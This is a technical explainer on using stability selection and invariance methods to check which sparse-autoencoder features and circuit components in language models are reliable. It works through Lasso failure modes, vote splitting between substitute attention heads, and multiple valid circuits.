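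Stability-driven matrix factorisation chooses the dictionary size that gives the best agreement between runs. For each candidate size, it factorises the data from many random starting points, matches the resulting patterns by correlation, and measures how much the dictionaries differ. Paulo and Belrose found that a smaller share of SAE features recurs from run to run when the dictionary is larger, so for SAEs this rule would tend to favour small dictionaries. A researcher would have to weigh that stability against the detail that a small dictionary misses.

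### How often SAE features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the language model Pythia-160M, using different seeds. They matched the features of the two SAEs one-to-one, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction (which determines how strongly a feature responds to an input). They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with SAEs four times as large, 30% were shared.

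Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each of the other eight runs, only 1.3% would appear in just one. Some features must therefore recur far more reliably than others.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with TopK, which keeps only the k most active features for each token (here 64). With a cutoff of 0.7, 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% recurred in at most 5%. When they applied the same method to a GPT-2 with random weights, they found few stable features, even though many of the features got plausible automatic explanations.

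The share of stable features depends heavily on the SAE's design. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs per setting on Pythia-70M and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. The stable share was 64% for k = 64, 56% for k = 128 and 3% for k = 256. At k = 256, most features never fired, and only about 16% of those that did were stable. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of features were stable in SAEs that use a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, at a similar number of active features, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

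Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They argue that researchers should prioritize consistency and report that TopK SAEs can score about 0.80 on language model activations. This score is the average cosine similarity between features matched one-to-one across runs, not the share of features that recur. An average of 0.80 could mean that 65% of features have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the other 35% have one of 0.52.

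They also adapt a theorem under which two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features. It requires every input to be an exact combination of k features, no two such combinations to give the same result, and the data to cover enough combinations. For a dictionary of d features, the theorem guarantees a sufficient set of

k × C(d, k)²

examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. In their artificial test, with d = 16 and k = 3, this is 940,800. They used only 50,000 examples, and TopK still recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97. For d = 16,384 and k = 64, the number has more than 360 digits. The theorem shows that consistency is possible in principle, but it gives no assurance that an SAE trained on real data will achieve it.

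Features that fail to recur are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although unstable features changed between runs, together they spanned a similar subspace each time. They reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 recurred almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time, because different sets of directions can describe the same plane. In such cases, a researcher can report the subspace as stable without claiming that any one direction is. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all unstable features arise this way.

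Ensembling also uses several SAEs, but it keeps every feature instead of voting, including features that appear only once and duplicates. Gadgil and colleagues average the reconstructions of eight SAEs, which amounts to putting all their features into one large dictionary. In a test that removed the 20 features most related to gender, the ensemble did worse than a single SAE of the same total size. They suggest that similar features left in the dictionary may be the reason.

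They report that ensembles are more stable, scoring 0.63 to 0.75 compared with 0.20 to 0.37 for the single large SAEs. Part of this advantage comes from how they measure stability, because they take each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in four other training runs. For ensembles, four runs contain 32 separately trained SAEs. A feature with a 5% chance of appearing in any one SAE has an 81% chance of appearing in at least one of 32, but only a 19% chance with four. The score therefore rises with the number of SAEs even if individual features are no more likely to recur.

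### Separating the seed from the data

Himberg and Hyvärinen (2003), in *ICASSO*, give two reasons why a learned component may be unreliable. The dataset is finite, which causes statistical error, and the algorithm can reach different, equally good solutions depending on where it starts. For SAEs, the training data cause the first kind of variation and the random seed causes the second.

Most of the evidence on SAEs comes from runs that differ only in their seed. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes features easier to match and that their results may not hold if the order changes. Gadgil and colleagues also kept the data fixed, partly because bootstrapping such large datasets takes too much memory and storage. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with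 End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed determines both the starting weights and the data sample. Two seeds gave similar results, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the starting weights from the effect of the data sample.

A researcher can separate them by training SAEs from several seeds on each of several subsamples. Suppose there are ten subsamples and ten seeds for each, and two features both have a selection frequency of 0.5:

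| Feature | Five of the subsamples | The other five | Overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Found with all 10 seeds | Found with no seed | 0.5 |
| Y | Found with 5 of 10 seeds | Found with 5 of 10 seeds | 0.5 |

Feature X depends on the data, so the researcher should look for what differs between the subsamples or collect more text. Feature Y depends on the starting weights, so more text of the same kind may not help. An experiment with a single dataset would give X a frequency of either 0 or 1 and would not show that X depends on the data.

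The seeds should also differ between subsamples, because SAEs that start from the same weights may be easier to match. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this made matching easier in an earlier study, which matched features across the layers of Gemma 2. They learned that all the SAEs it used had started from the same seed.

The bounds on false selections apply only if each half of the data has its own SAE, trained with its own seed. The anchor must also be trained on separate data, because an anchor trained on the full dataset would depend on both halves.

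Even then, the bound is useless for an entire dictionary. In the GPT-2 experiments, an anchor feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs on average, so q would be about 0.75 × 16,384 = 12,288. At τ = 0.9, the 2010 bound would allow about 11,500 false selections. The bound becomes useful if the researcher matches only a small selection of features. For example, the researcher could train a separate SAE on each half, pick the 20 features that best separate the two sets of reviews, and match only those to the anchor one-to-one. Then q is at most 20, and the bound is 0.03, as it was for the fixed dictionary before excluding features that never fire.

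## Wrong components that pass the vote

A component that is wrongly selected on every subsample has a selection frequency of 1. The extreme case is the selector, described in the section on certificates, that always returns the first 50 components on its list. All 50 pass every threshold and every certificate, and the Jaccard index and Φ are both 1. If the list has 1,000 components in arbitrary order and 5% are relevant, about 47 of the 50 will be irrelevant.

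Nobody would use this selector, but real selectors also favor some components regardless of which examples they are given. Subsampling measures how much a selector's choices vary, so it cannot reveal an error that the selector makes on every subsample.

### A false variable that the Lasso always selects

Meinshausen and Bühlmann demonstrate this with simulated data on 200 variables and 200 observations. Only the first two variables affect the outcome:

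Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

The third variable, X₃, has no effect but has a correlation of ρ with both X₁ and X₂. All the other variables are independent. When ρ is above 0.5, the Lasso always includes X₃ along with the two real causes.

This happens because the Lasso shrinks coefficients. Suppose that only X₁ and X₂ are in the model. The Lasso stops λ/2 short of each true coefficient, so (λ/2)(X₁ + X₂) remains unexplained. X₃ is correlated with both parts of this remainder. Moving its coefficient away from zero by a tiny amount ε lowers the squared error by 2ρλε and raises the penalty by λε, so the Lasso adds X₃ whenever 2ρ is above 1. This condition doesn't depend on λ, so when it holds, no choice of λ selects the two real causes without X₃.

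With ρ = 0.6, X₃ has a higher correlation with the outcome (0.8) than either real cause (0.67). Random halves of the data have nearly the same correlations, so X₃ is selected in almost every half. For q = 5 and τ = 0.9, the 2010 formula gives 0.16 expected false selections, but X₃, which violates the exchangeability assumption, alone adds about one false selection.

The general rule is the irrepresentable condition. The Lasso can reliably find the right variables, given enough data, only if every irrelevant variable k satisfies

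|sign(β_S)ᵀ (X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹ X_SᵀXₖ| < 1

Here X_S contains the data for the relevant variables, and sign(β_S) lists whether each one raises (+1) or lowers (−1) the outcome. The rest of the expression gives the coefficients from a regression of Xₖ on the relevant variables. The condition requires that, after flipping the sign of each coefficient whose variable lowers the outcome, the sum of all the coefficients is between −1 and 1. In the simulation the sum is ρ + ρ = 2ρ. If X₂ lowered the outcome, the sum would be ρ − ρ = 0 and X₃ would meet the condition.

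*Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008) summarises the condition as requiring that relevant and irrelevant variables not be too strongly correlated. However, many weak correlations can together break it too. If 20 independent causes all raise the outcome, an irrelevant variable breaks the condition when its correlation with each is just above 0.05. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) notes that the condition can become restrictive when there are many variables, which explains why the Lasso tends to select so many false ones.

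### Randomising the penalties

The randomised Lasso from the riboflavin test can lower the frequency of variables like X₃. The random factors by which it multiplies the penalties lie between 1 and 1/α, where the researcher chooses α. If the three penalties are λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, the argument above shows that X₃ enters a model containing X₁ and X₂ when

ρ(λ₁ + λ₂) > λ₃

If ρ = 0.6, α = 0.2, and each factor is 1 or 5 with equal probability, then each penalty is λ or 5λ, which gives eight equally likely combinations. X₃ stays out in three of them, when its own penalty is high and at least one of the others is low, so its selection frequency falls from 1 to 5/8, or about 0.63. Ignoring noise, the real causes enter in all eight combinations if λ is 0.1, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps them and drops X₃. In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulation, the randomised Lasso also selected the real causes almost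 every time and X₃ much less often.

A lower α gives more protection against strong correlations. With ρ = 0.7, X₃ enters in seven of the eight combinations for α = 0.5 but in only five for α = 0.2. But a lower α can also make real causes drop out. With ρ = 0.7, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the Lasso selects X₃ and neither real cause when X₃ has the low penalty and both causes have the high one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend values of α between 0.2 and 0.8.

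They also prove that the method can work when the irrepresentable condition fails, as long as no small group of variables is close to redundant. With high probability, a sufficiently high threshold then removes every irrelevant variable and keeps every relevant one with a large enough coefficient. The theorem doesn't give a value for this threshold. It also assumes at least seven relevant variables, so it doesn't cover the simulation with two.

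In a larger set of 64 simulated settings, subsampling alone found about as many correct variables as the underlying method when the predictors were independent, and at least as many in the other settings. Adding random penalties helped when many variables violated the irrepresentable condition, for example when ten hidden factors influenced all the predictors.

Random penalties help only because X₁ and X₂ are in the dataset and can replace X₃. If nobody had measured them, X₃ would be the best available predictor, and the method would select it under any of these penalties. The method also relies on variables competing to explain the same outcome. EAP-IG scores every edge separately, so randomly raising the cutoff for some edges would lower the frequencies of all edges with modest scores, whether or not they matter.

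### How the problem appears in neural networks

In circuit discovery, the most familiar reason a wrong component passes the vote is that the examples share a cue. Anani and colleagues show that their certified circuit for digital watches drops neurons that respond to hands and wrists, and they conclude that certification removes spurious cues. That depends on how many of the photographs show a wrist, because if most of them do, wrists will be common in the subsamples too and the neurons that respond to them can pass.

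Suppose a neuron scores 2 on photographs with a wrist and 0 on the others, and the cutoff is 1. An ordinary search includes the neuron if more than half of the photographs show a wrist. In the simplified calculation for Anani and colleagues' image settings, certification requires the mean score to exceed the cutoff by 0.36 standard deviations, which takes wrists in about two thirds of the photographs. Certification therefore removes the neuron only if the share is between a half and two thirds. If every watch is photographed on a wrist, the wrist neuron passes as easily as one that responds to the watch face. Anani and colleagues did not test a cue that appears in every image.

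Every subsample selects such a neuron. The problem appears only in new photographs without wrists, where the neuron is no longer selected. The model may really use wrists to recognise watches, and if so, the neuron is a correct finding about the model on the original photographs. But it would be wrong to describe the neuron as part of how the model represents watches in general.

Some components are active on almost every input. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied SAE features that fire very often. When they removed the subspace these features occupy and retrained the SAE, few new ones emerged, which suggests that the features reflect the model's activations rather than an accident of training. Some track position in the text, and others track part of speech. A selector that ranks features by average activation will return them for almost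 any dataset. Comparing two sets of texts cancels most of them out, but if five-star reviews are longer than one-star reviews, a position feature can separate the two in every subsample. The symptom is a component whose selection frequency is near 1 for several unrelated behaviours, which means it is not specific to any of them, though it may be necessary for all.

A scoring method can also overestimate the same component every time. In the example from Wu and colleagues, EAP-IG gives a score of 10 to an edge with an effect of 2, and it would make the same error on every prompt with that pattern of gradients. More data makes the wrong selection more likely. Suppose an edge has a true average effect of 0.05, the method adds 0.07, and the cutoff is 0.10. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the selector picks the edge 66% of the time from 100 prompts and 98% of the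 time from 2,500. A researcher can recognize such an edge by its high selection frequency and small effect under exact activation patching. The edge may also disappear when the researcher switches to another scoring method.

A selector that must return a fixed number of components will do so even when none are relevant. With the share set to 60%, the image selector that Anani and colleagues use has to return about 154 of the 256 neurons at the network's first stage. If none of them is specific to the category, the selector may choose neurons that are slightly more active on photographs in general, and it will choose those on every subsample. Even if the ranking were random on each subsample, every neuron would have a selection frequency of about 0.6, so a threshold of 0.6 would keep roughly half of them. A sign of this problem is that every stage keeps many neurons, including stages where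 their scores are close to zero or barely differ from those of the rejected neurons. Anani and colleagues suggest setting a separate share for each layer, but a minimum score would address the problem more directly because it allows a layer to return no neurons.

Near-duplicate examples undermine the comparison between halves. Suppose the selector picks an edge only when one unusual prompt is in the subsample. Each complementary pair has that prompt in only one half, so the edge's frequency cannot exceed 0.5. If the dataset of 100 prompts contains ten near-copies of it, both halves have at least one copy in 99.9% of splits, and the frequency can approach 1. The two halves are no longer independent, so the bounds on false selections don't apply. The edge will score high on the near-identical prompts and low on the rest. Its frequency will fall sharply if the researcher removes the copies or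 always puts them in the same half.

### Invariance across different conditions

Random subsets of a dataset differ only by chance, so a cue that appears in every example also appears in every subset. To test whether a component depends on the cue, the researcher needs data in which the cue is absent or altered.

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) makes systematic use of such differences. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced it in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015). It starts from the idea that if a set of variables contains all the direct causes of an outcome Y and nothing else, the relationship between the set and Y stays the same when conditions change, provided nothing interferes with Y itself. In the linear version, every condition e must satisfy

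Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ + εᵉ

with the same intercept μ, the same coefficients γ and the same distribution of the noise ε. The noise must also be independent of the causes. The distribution of the variables X can change freely, and the researcher does not need to know which of them changed.

The faster of their two versions works as follows:

1. For every possible set of variables, including the empty set, fit a regression of Y on that set using all the data.
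2. Test whether the errors of the regression have the same mean and variance in every condition. Reject the set if they do not.
3. Return only the variables that are in all the sets that passed.

If each test wrongly rejects a true set with probability at most α, the set of real causes passes with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, step 3 can return only real causes. The chance of returning even one false cause is therefore at most α.

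X₃ from the simulation shows what the method can and cannot find. Suppose X₁ and X₂ produce X₃ through the equation X₃ = 0.6X₁ + 0.6X₂ + noise, and the researcher has unlimited data from two conditions.

| Difference between the conditions | Sets that pass | ICP returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Nothing |
| X₃ has more noise | Empty set, {X₁}, {X₂}, {X₁, X₂}, {X₁, X₂, X₃} | Nothing |
| The mean of X₁ is higher by 1 | {X₁}, {X₁, X₂}, {X₁, X₃}, {X₁, X₂, X₃} | X₁ |
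| The means of X₁ and X₂ are both higher by 1 | {X₁, X₂}, {X₁, X₂, X₃} | X₁ and X₂ |

ICP never returns X₃, but it finds a real cause only if the conditions differ in a way that reveals it. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 settings with 1,000 datasets each. ICP kept the rate of false findings at or below the intended 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more in some settings. But ICP was the best method for finding the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for a method called LiNGAM.

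The guarantee assumes that the conditions don't change the mechanism that produces Y. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) calls this assumption modularity and notes that the conditions may still change the causes of Y. Basic ICP also assumes that no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) points out that a hidden common cause can make a false relationship look invariant if none of the conditions disturbs it. When the assumptions fail, ICP often rejects every set and returns nothing, but it can return a variable that is not a direct cause.

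### Splitting a circuit dataset by condition

ICP itself is poorly suited to circuit discovery. The outcome would be the model's score for the right answer, and the variables would be its components' activations. Modularity is easy to satisfy because the weights are the same for every input. But ICP is designed to find direct causes, and a circuit also includes early components that affect the output only through later ones. Linear regressions may also fit a neural network so badly that even the right set of components fails the test.

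Another obstacle is that the number of sets doubles with each additional component. For 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues used boosting to pick ten candidate causes for each gene and tested only sets of up to three, which left 176 sets per gene. Stability selection with a lenient threshold could pick the candidates instead of boosting, but ICP would miss any cause that this first step left out.

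A simpler approach is to run stability selection separately in each condition and keep only the components that reach the threshold in all of them. This borrows the idea of invariance without the guarantee. In a made-up dataset of 100 watch photographs, the selection frequencies might be:

| Neuron responds to | All 100 photographs | 70 on a wrist | 30 on a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch faces | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
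| Wrists | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Almost any image | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Pooling the photographs hides the difference because most of them include wrists. The separate runs show it, though 30 photographs are few for subsampling and the researcher should collect more. For indirect object identification, the conditions could be different templates, different orders of the two names, or prompts with and without distractions. Anani and colleagues' shifted images and prompts are already suitable, and their repeated searches on the shifted images could give a separate frequency for each neuron in each dataset.

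The researcher should define the conditions by properties of the input, such as its background or template. Peters and colleagues warn against splits based on the outcome or anything the outcome affects. Separating the prompts the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong would break this rule, because the split itself could create or hide differences between the groups.

Splitting the data into more conditions can expose more shared cues, but it leaves fewer examples in each condition. A strict rule may also reject a component that narrowly misses the threshold in one small condition. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) uses ICP to give features a continuous invariance score rather than an all-or-nothing decision. A circuit researcher could similarly report each component's lowest selection frequency across the conditions.

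The neuron that responds to almost any image passes in both conditions, and so would the selector that always returns the same 50 components. To expose them, researchers need data in which the behaviour is absent, such as photographs of other objects, or the null runs covered under "Checking and reporting a run". They can also ablate the neuron in each condition. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) notes that the results of causal discovery are hard to validate with the data at hand, but in a neural network researchers can intervene directly on the suspected cause.

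## Right components that fail the vote

Stability selection can also drop components that the model needs. This often happens because the selector picks a needed component on some subsamples and a substitute, or nothing, on the others. The needed component may then be selected about as often as one picked by chance.

### Substitutes that split the vote

Suppose two attention heads can do the same job and a circuit needs only one of them. A selector that favors small circuits will keep one head and drop the other. If small differences between subsamples determine which one it keeps, each head has a selection frequency of about 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 drops both, although every run included one of them. With five interchangeable heads, each would have a frequency of only 0.2.

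Two heads can both reach 0.6 only if the selector picks at least 1.2 of them per run on average.

Splitting happens only when keeping one component makes the selector less likely to keep another. When a greedy method such as ACDC removes the first of two redundant heads, the output changes little because the second does the same job. Removing the second would then break the circuit, so the method keeps it. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that greedy pruning has to choose between redundant routes and that small differences in the inputs can change the choice. If the method always tests the heads in the same order, it may keep the same head every time, so that one head has a selection frequency of 1 and the other 0. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so the edges of two heads that contribute equally tend to pass or fail together.

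GPT-2 small contains a real case of substitution. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the model's performance on the IOI task to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of them, the Name Mover Heads, copy the correct name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They named the eight most influential of these Backup Name Mover Heads. They suspect the model learned this because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but they did not test that explanation.

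These backups are imperfect substitutes. Only four of the eight closely resembled Name Mover Heads before the ablation. A selector that measures each head's effect in the intact model would probably select the backups on few subsamples. A greedy selector could remove a Name Mover on one subsample and a backup on the next, which would split the vote between them.

An ordinary faithfulness test can miss the loss of the backups. A simpler circuit without them reproduced the model's preference for the correct name about as well as the full 26-head circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore also test completeness by ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model and comparing the results. When the Name Movers are ablated, the whole model still works, but a circuit that lacks the backups has no heads left to copy the name.

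Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, analyse vote splitting in the Lasso. In their model, an outcome depends on a hidden variable Z and a slightly weaker variable W:

Y = βZ + W + noise, with β slightly above 1

The researcher can observe W but has only two noisy copies of Z. As the penalty falls, one copy of Z enters the Lasso model first. It explains most of what the other copy would, so W enters next. If the selector stops at two variables, W's selection frequency approaches 1 as the dataset grows, while each copy's approaches 0.5. Stability selection therefore ranks W first, even though either copy alone would predict the outcome better than W alone.

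The proof needs more than about 44,000 observations in each half-sample, but the problem also appears in much smaller datasets. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 observations of ten copies of Z, each with a correlation of 0.9 with Z, along with ten weaker relevant variables and 80 irrelevant ones. In the example they show, the copies had lower selection frequencies than many of the weaker variables. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, stability selection predicted new data worse than the plain Lasso for most model sizes.

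The copies do not cause the outcome, so a researcher who wants only direct causes might not mind losing one of them. Losing all of them is worse, because then nothing in the kept set reflects the strongest cause.

### Counting votes for groups

The simplest remedy is to count how often the selector picks at least one member of a group of related variables. In the original paper, Meinshausen and Bühlmann define selection probabilities for sets of variables as well as single ones, and suggest either this count or a count of how often a run includes every member of the group. Both counts use votes the researcher has already collected.

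Two heads with a frequency of 0.5 each could have any of these patterns:

| How the selector picks the heads | Head 1 | Head 2 | At least one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exactly one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Always together or not at all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With τ = 0.6, the group passes in the first two cases. Two unrelated heads would also reach 0.75, as in the second case, so passing is not evidence of substitution. The researcher should compare the group's frequency with the value expected if the selector picked the heads independently. Even a frequency of 1 could arise without substitution, if each head handles a different kind of prompt. Ablation can separate these explanations. If the heads are substitutes, removing either one should do little damage on any prompt, while removing both should do much more.

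A large group of irrelevant components can pass the vote by chance. If each of 20 has an independent 5% chance of selection, at least one is selected in 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of runs.

Faletto and Bien's method, cluster stability selection, uses the at-least-one count. The researcher first divides all the variables into clusters, using prior knowledge or a clustering algorithm. Each cluster that passes the vote then contributes one new variable, a weighted average of its members. The weights can be equal, proportional to the members' selection frequencies, or zero for all but the most frequently selected member. Averaging several noisy copies of Z gives a better estimate of Z than a single copy. In a circuit, the researcher would instead keep all the heads in the group or choose one and list the others as alternatives.

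The bound of Shah and Samworth still holds if we count clusters instead of components. Suppose 1,000 components form 500 pairs, and the selector returns 50 components from 50 different pairs. At τ = 0.9, the procedure keeps on average at most 50²/(0.8 × 500) = 6.25 unlikely pairs, compared with 3.1 unlikely components without grouping. If the selector always returns both members of a pair, its 50 components form only 25 pairs and the bound falls to 1.6. The theorem allows any fixed division into clusters, but it does not cover clusters chosen after seeing which components split the vote.

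Running the selector on random subsets of the components, as Beinrucker and colleagues do, can help without predefined groups. If each run randomly splits the components into two parts, two perfect substitutes land in different parts half the time, and the selector can then pick both. When they land in the same part, each has a 50% chance of being picked. Each substitute's selection frequency rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, enough to pass a threshold of 0.6. But false variables can also benefit when their competitors are missing. For example, X₃, the false variable from the previous section, would be the best available predictor in any part without X₁ and X₂.

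Using larger components has a similar effect to grouping. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples on six tasks and five language models. Each circuit contained the top 10% of components by EAP-IG score. When the components were attention heads and whole MLPs, those selected on at least half of the examples made up a median of 89% of each circuit. When the components were single MLP neurons, the median was 4%.

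The heads and MLPs were more stable than the neurons but much less specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own heads and MLPs lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. A group large enough to pass every vote may therefore be of little use for explaining the behaviour in question.

### Components that only some examples need

A component can also lose votes because the model uses it for only a minority of the examples. Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts and the selector keeps edges with an average score of at least 0.19. One edge scores 0.2 on every prompt, while another scores 1 on the 20 prompts with a different sentence structure and 0 on the rest.

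Both edges average 0.2 over the full dataset, so a single run keeps both. The first also averages 0.2 on every half, so its selection frequency is 1. The second reaches the cutoff only when a half contains at least ten of the 20 special prompts, which happens about 60% of the time. A selection-frequency threshold of 0.9 therefore drops the second edge, even though it has a large effect on every prompt where the model uses it.

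If the researcher analyses the 20 prompts separately, the second edge scores 1 on all of them and the selector picks it every time. Splitting the dataset first is better when the researcher can recognise the types from the input, the model handles them differently, and each type has enough examples. Wu and colleagues' agreement templates are one candidate, and IOI may be another. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits formed recurring families.

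The researcher can combine the circuits for the different types to describe the whole task. The bounds on expected false selections add up, so two circuits with at most one expected false selection each give a combined circuit with at most two.

An unnecessary split leaves less data for each run. Splitting 200 prompts into four groups, for example, shrinks each half-sample from 100 prompts to 25, which makes relevant edges harder to tell from irrelevant ones.

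If the types are too small to analyse separately, the researcher can draw half of each type for every subsample. Each subsample then contains exactly ten of the 20 special prompts, and the second edge passes every time. Its frequency applies only to datasets with the same mix of prompts, and the edge would fail if special prompts made up 15% of the data instead of 20%.

### Subsamples with too little data

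Relevant components also lose votes when the subsamples are too small. The earlier table compared a relevant and an irrelevant edge at subsample sizes down to 25 examples. With ten examples, the relevant edge has a 62% chance of selection and the irrelevant one 26%. With one example, the chances are 54% and 42%. Running the selector more often gives more precise estimates of these chances but doesn't change them.

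The image experiments by Anani and colleagues show how much data one selector needs. The third column below gives the average number of images left at the lowest deletion probability that achieves each radius with τ = 0.95.

| Images per category | Radius | Images per subsample | Accuracy of the certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 9 | No sharp drop yet |
| 50 | 11 | 3 | Clearly lower |
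| 50 | 59 | 0.5 | Clearly lower |
| 100 | 5 | 11 | Close to ordinary circuits |
| 500 | 11 | 26 | Stable |
| 1,000 | 59 | 10 | Above ordinary circuits on all five test sets |

The circuits worked well with roughly ten or more images per subsample and poorly with three or fewer. Ten is therefore a reasonable minimum for this selector, though noisier scores would require more. With 50 images and a fixed selection size, the certified circuits became less accurate but stayed about the same size. The problem was which neurons passed, so counting them would not have revealed it.

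Li and Subramani used the smallest possible subsample, one example per run. Raising the threshold from 50% to 85% removed nearly all the neurons from their consensus circuits. At the lower threshold, ablating the kept neurons reduced accuracy by about 51 points more than ablating an equal number of random ones. At the higher threshold, this difference was only 5 to 19 points, so the stricter vote had discarded neurons that mattered. The votes do not show whether those neurons failed because the model used them on only some examples or because scores from one example are too noisy. Running the selector on batches of similar examples would help distinguish these explanations, because averaging the scores reduces noise without mixing different types of examples.

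### Sets that no run selected

Even if every component in the kept set belongs there, the selector may never have returned the whole set in a single run. Suppose 20 components each have a selection frequency of 0.9. If the selector picks them independently, all 20 appear together in about 12% of runs (0.9²⁰). Without independence, the share could be anything from 0 to 90%. It could be zero because each component is missing from 10% of runs, so the absences of just 10 components could cover every run.

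To guarantee that the whole set appears in at least half of the runs, however the components' selections depend on one another, each of the 20 components needs a frequency of at least 0.975. It is easier to measure the set's selection probability, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann define it, by counting the runs that contain the whole set. A low count means that the set is a new combination, though not necessarily a wrong one. The good performance of circuits from individual runs is then no evidence that the kept set performs well.

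Thresholding edges one by one can also disconnect a circuit. Suppose the selector returns the path input → A → B → output on half of the subsamples and input → A → C → output on the other half. The edge from the input to A has a frequency of 1, and the other four edges have a frequency of 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 keeps only the first edge, so nothing connects A to the output, even though the selector returned a complete path on every subsample.

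In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define a circuit as a subgraph with at least one path from the input to the output, which rules out this result. Anani and colleagues' definition for edges includes every certified edge and the nodes it connects, but does not require a path. If all the other edges carry values from the corrupted input, a circuit without a path gives the same output as the model does on that input. Its faithfulness is then zero on Hanna and colleagues' scale.

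The researcher should therefore check whether the kept set contains a complete path before testing the set. If it doesn't, the researcher can treat B and C as a group to see that the selector always uses one of them. The researcher can then restore the path that was selected more often and label its edges as additions, because the bounds and certificates for the kept set do not cover them.

### When several circuits explain the same behaviour

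Splitting the vote between two heads is a small case of a more general problem. A network may have many circuits that explain its behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues call such explanations non-identifiable, a term from statistics for parameters that even unlimited data could not determine.

They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tested every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each of these circuits had an average of 536 possible interpretations, which assign a logical operation to each neuron. In the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits. These are not counts of separate mechanisms, because the circuits did not have to be minimal and many may differ only by edges that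 don't affect the output.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one subnetwork of GPT-2 small that performs IOI, then searched for a second, penalizing reuse of the first one's edges. The two have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96 (a Jaccard index of 0.041). Both rank the correct name above the wrong one on every test prompt. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance.

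They argue that these subnetworks differ from backup heads because both are active in the normal model. But when they removed the first subnetwork, the rest of the model chose the correct name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though it still contained 93% of the second subnetwork's edges. Either the 96 edges the two subnetworks share are essential, or the other remaining edges interfere.

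The subnetworks were optimised with every other edge set to zero, so they may solve the task in ways that the full model does not. The choice of ablation can also reverse the conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with resampled ones led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

If a selector returned each of the two IOI subnetworks half of the time, a threshold of 0.6 would keep only the 96 shared edges. The vote is no evidence that these edges could perform the task alone. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would keep all 2,351 edges from both subnetworks, a combination that no run had tested. If the selector always returned the first subnetwork, all of that subnetwork's edges would have a frequency of 1, and there would be no sign of the second.

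A selection frequency therefore measures only how common a component is among the circuits that this selector finds. A component with a frequency of 0.5 may be essential to one of two valid circuits, and even a component with a frequency of 1 may be replaceable. Chen and colleagues also found a three-edge subnetwork for IOI, and they could exclude any one of its edges and still find another subnetwork that performed well.

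If several circuits may be valid, the researcher should compare the sets from different runs before counting votes for components. If the sets form distinct groups, it makes sense to report a circuit for each group, along with the group's share of the runs. The standard bounds do not cover these circuits, because the groups depend on the selections themselves. If there are no clear groups, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select. The researcher can then test whether that set performs the task.

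Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if the purpose is to predict or control the model. For example, a researcher who edits a circuit to change a behaviour can check whether the edit works. Finding one circuit that works, however stable, does not show that it is the only mechanism, and the model may still produce the behaviour by another route after the edit.

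## Checking and reporting a run

Selection frequencies can look convincing even when the selector makes the same mistake on every subsample, or when no single run selected all the kept components together. Detecting these problems requires extra runs and data that the selector has not used.

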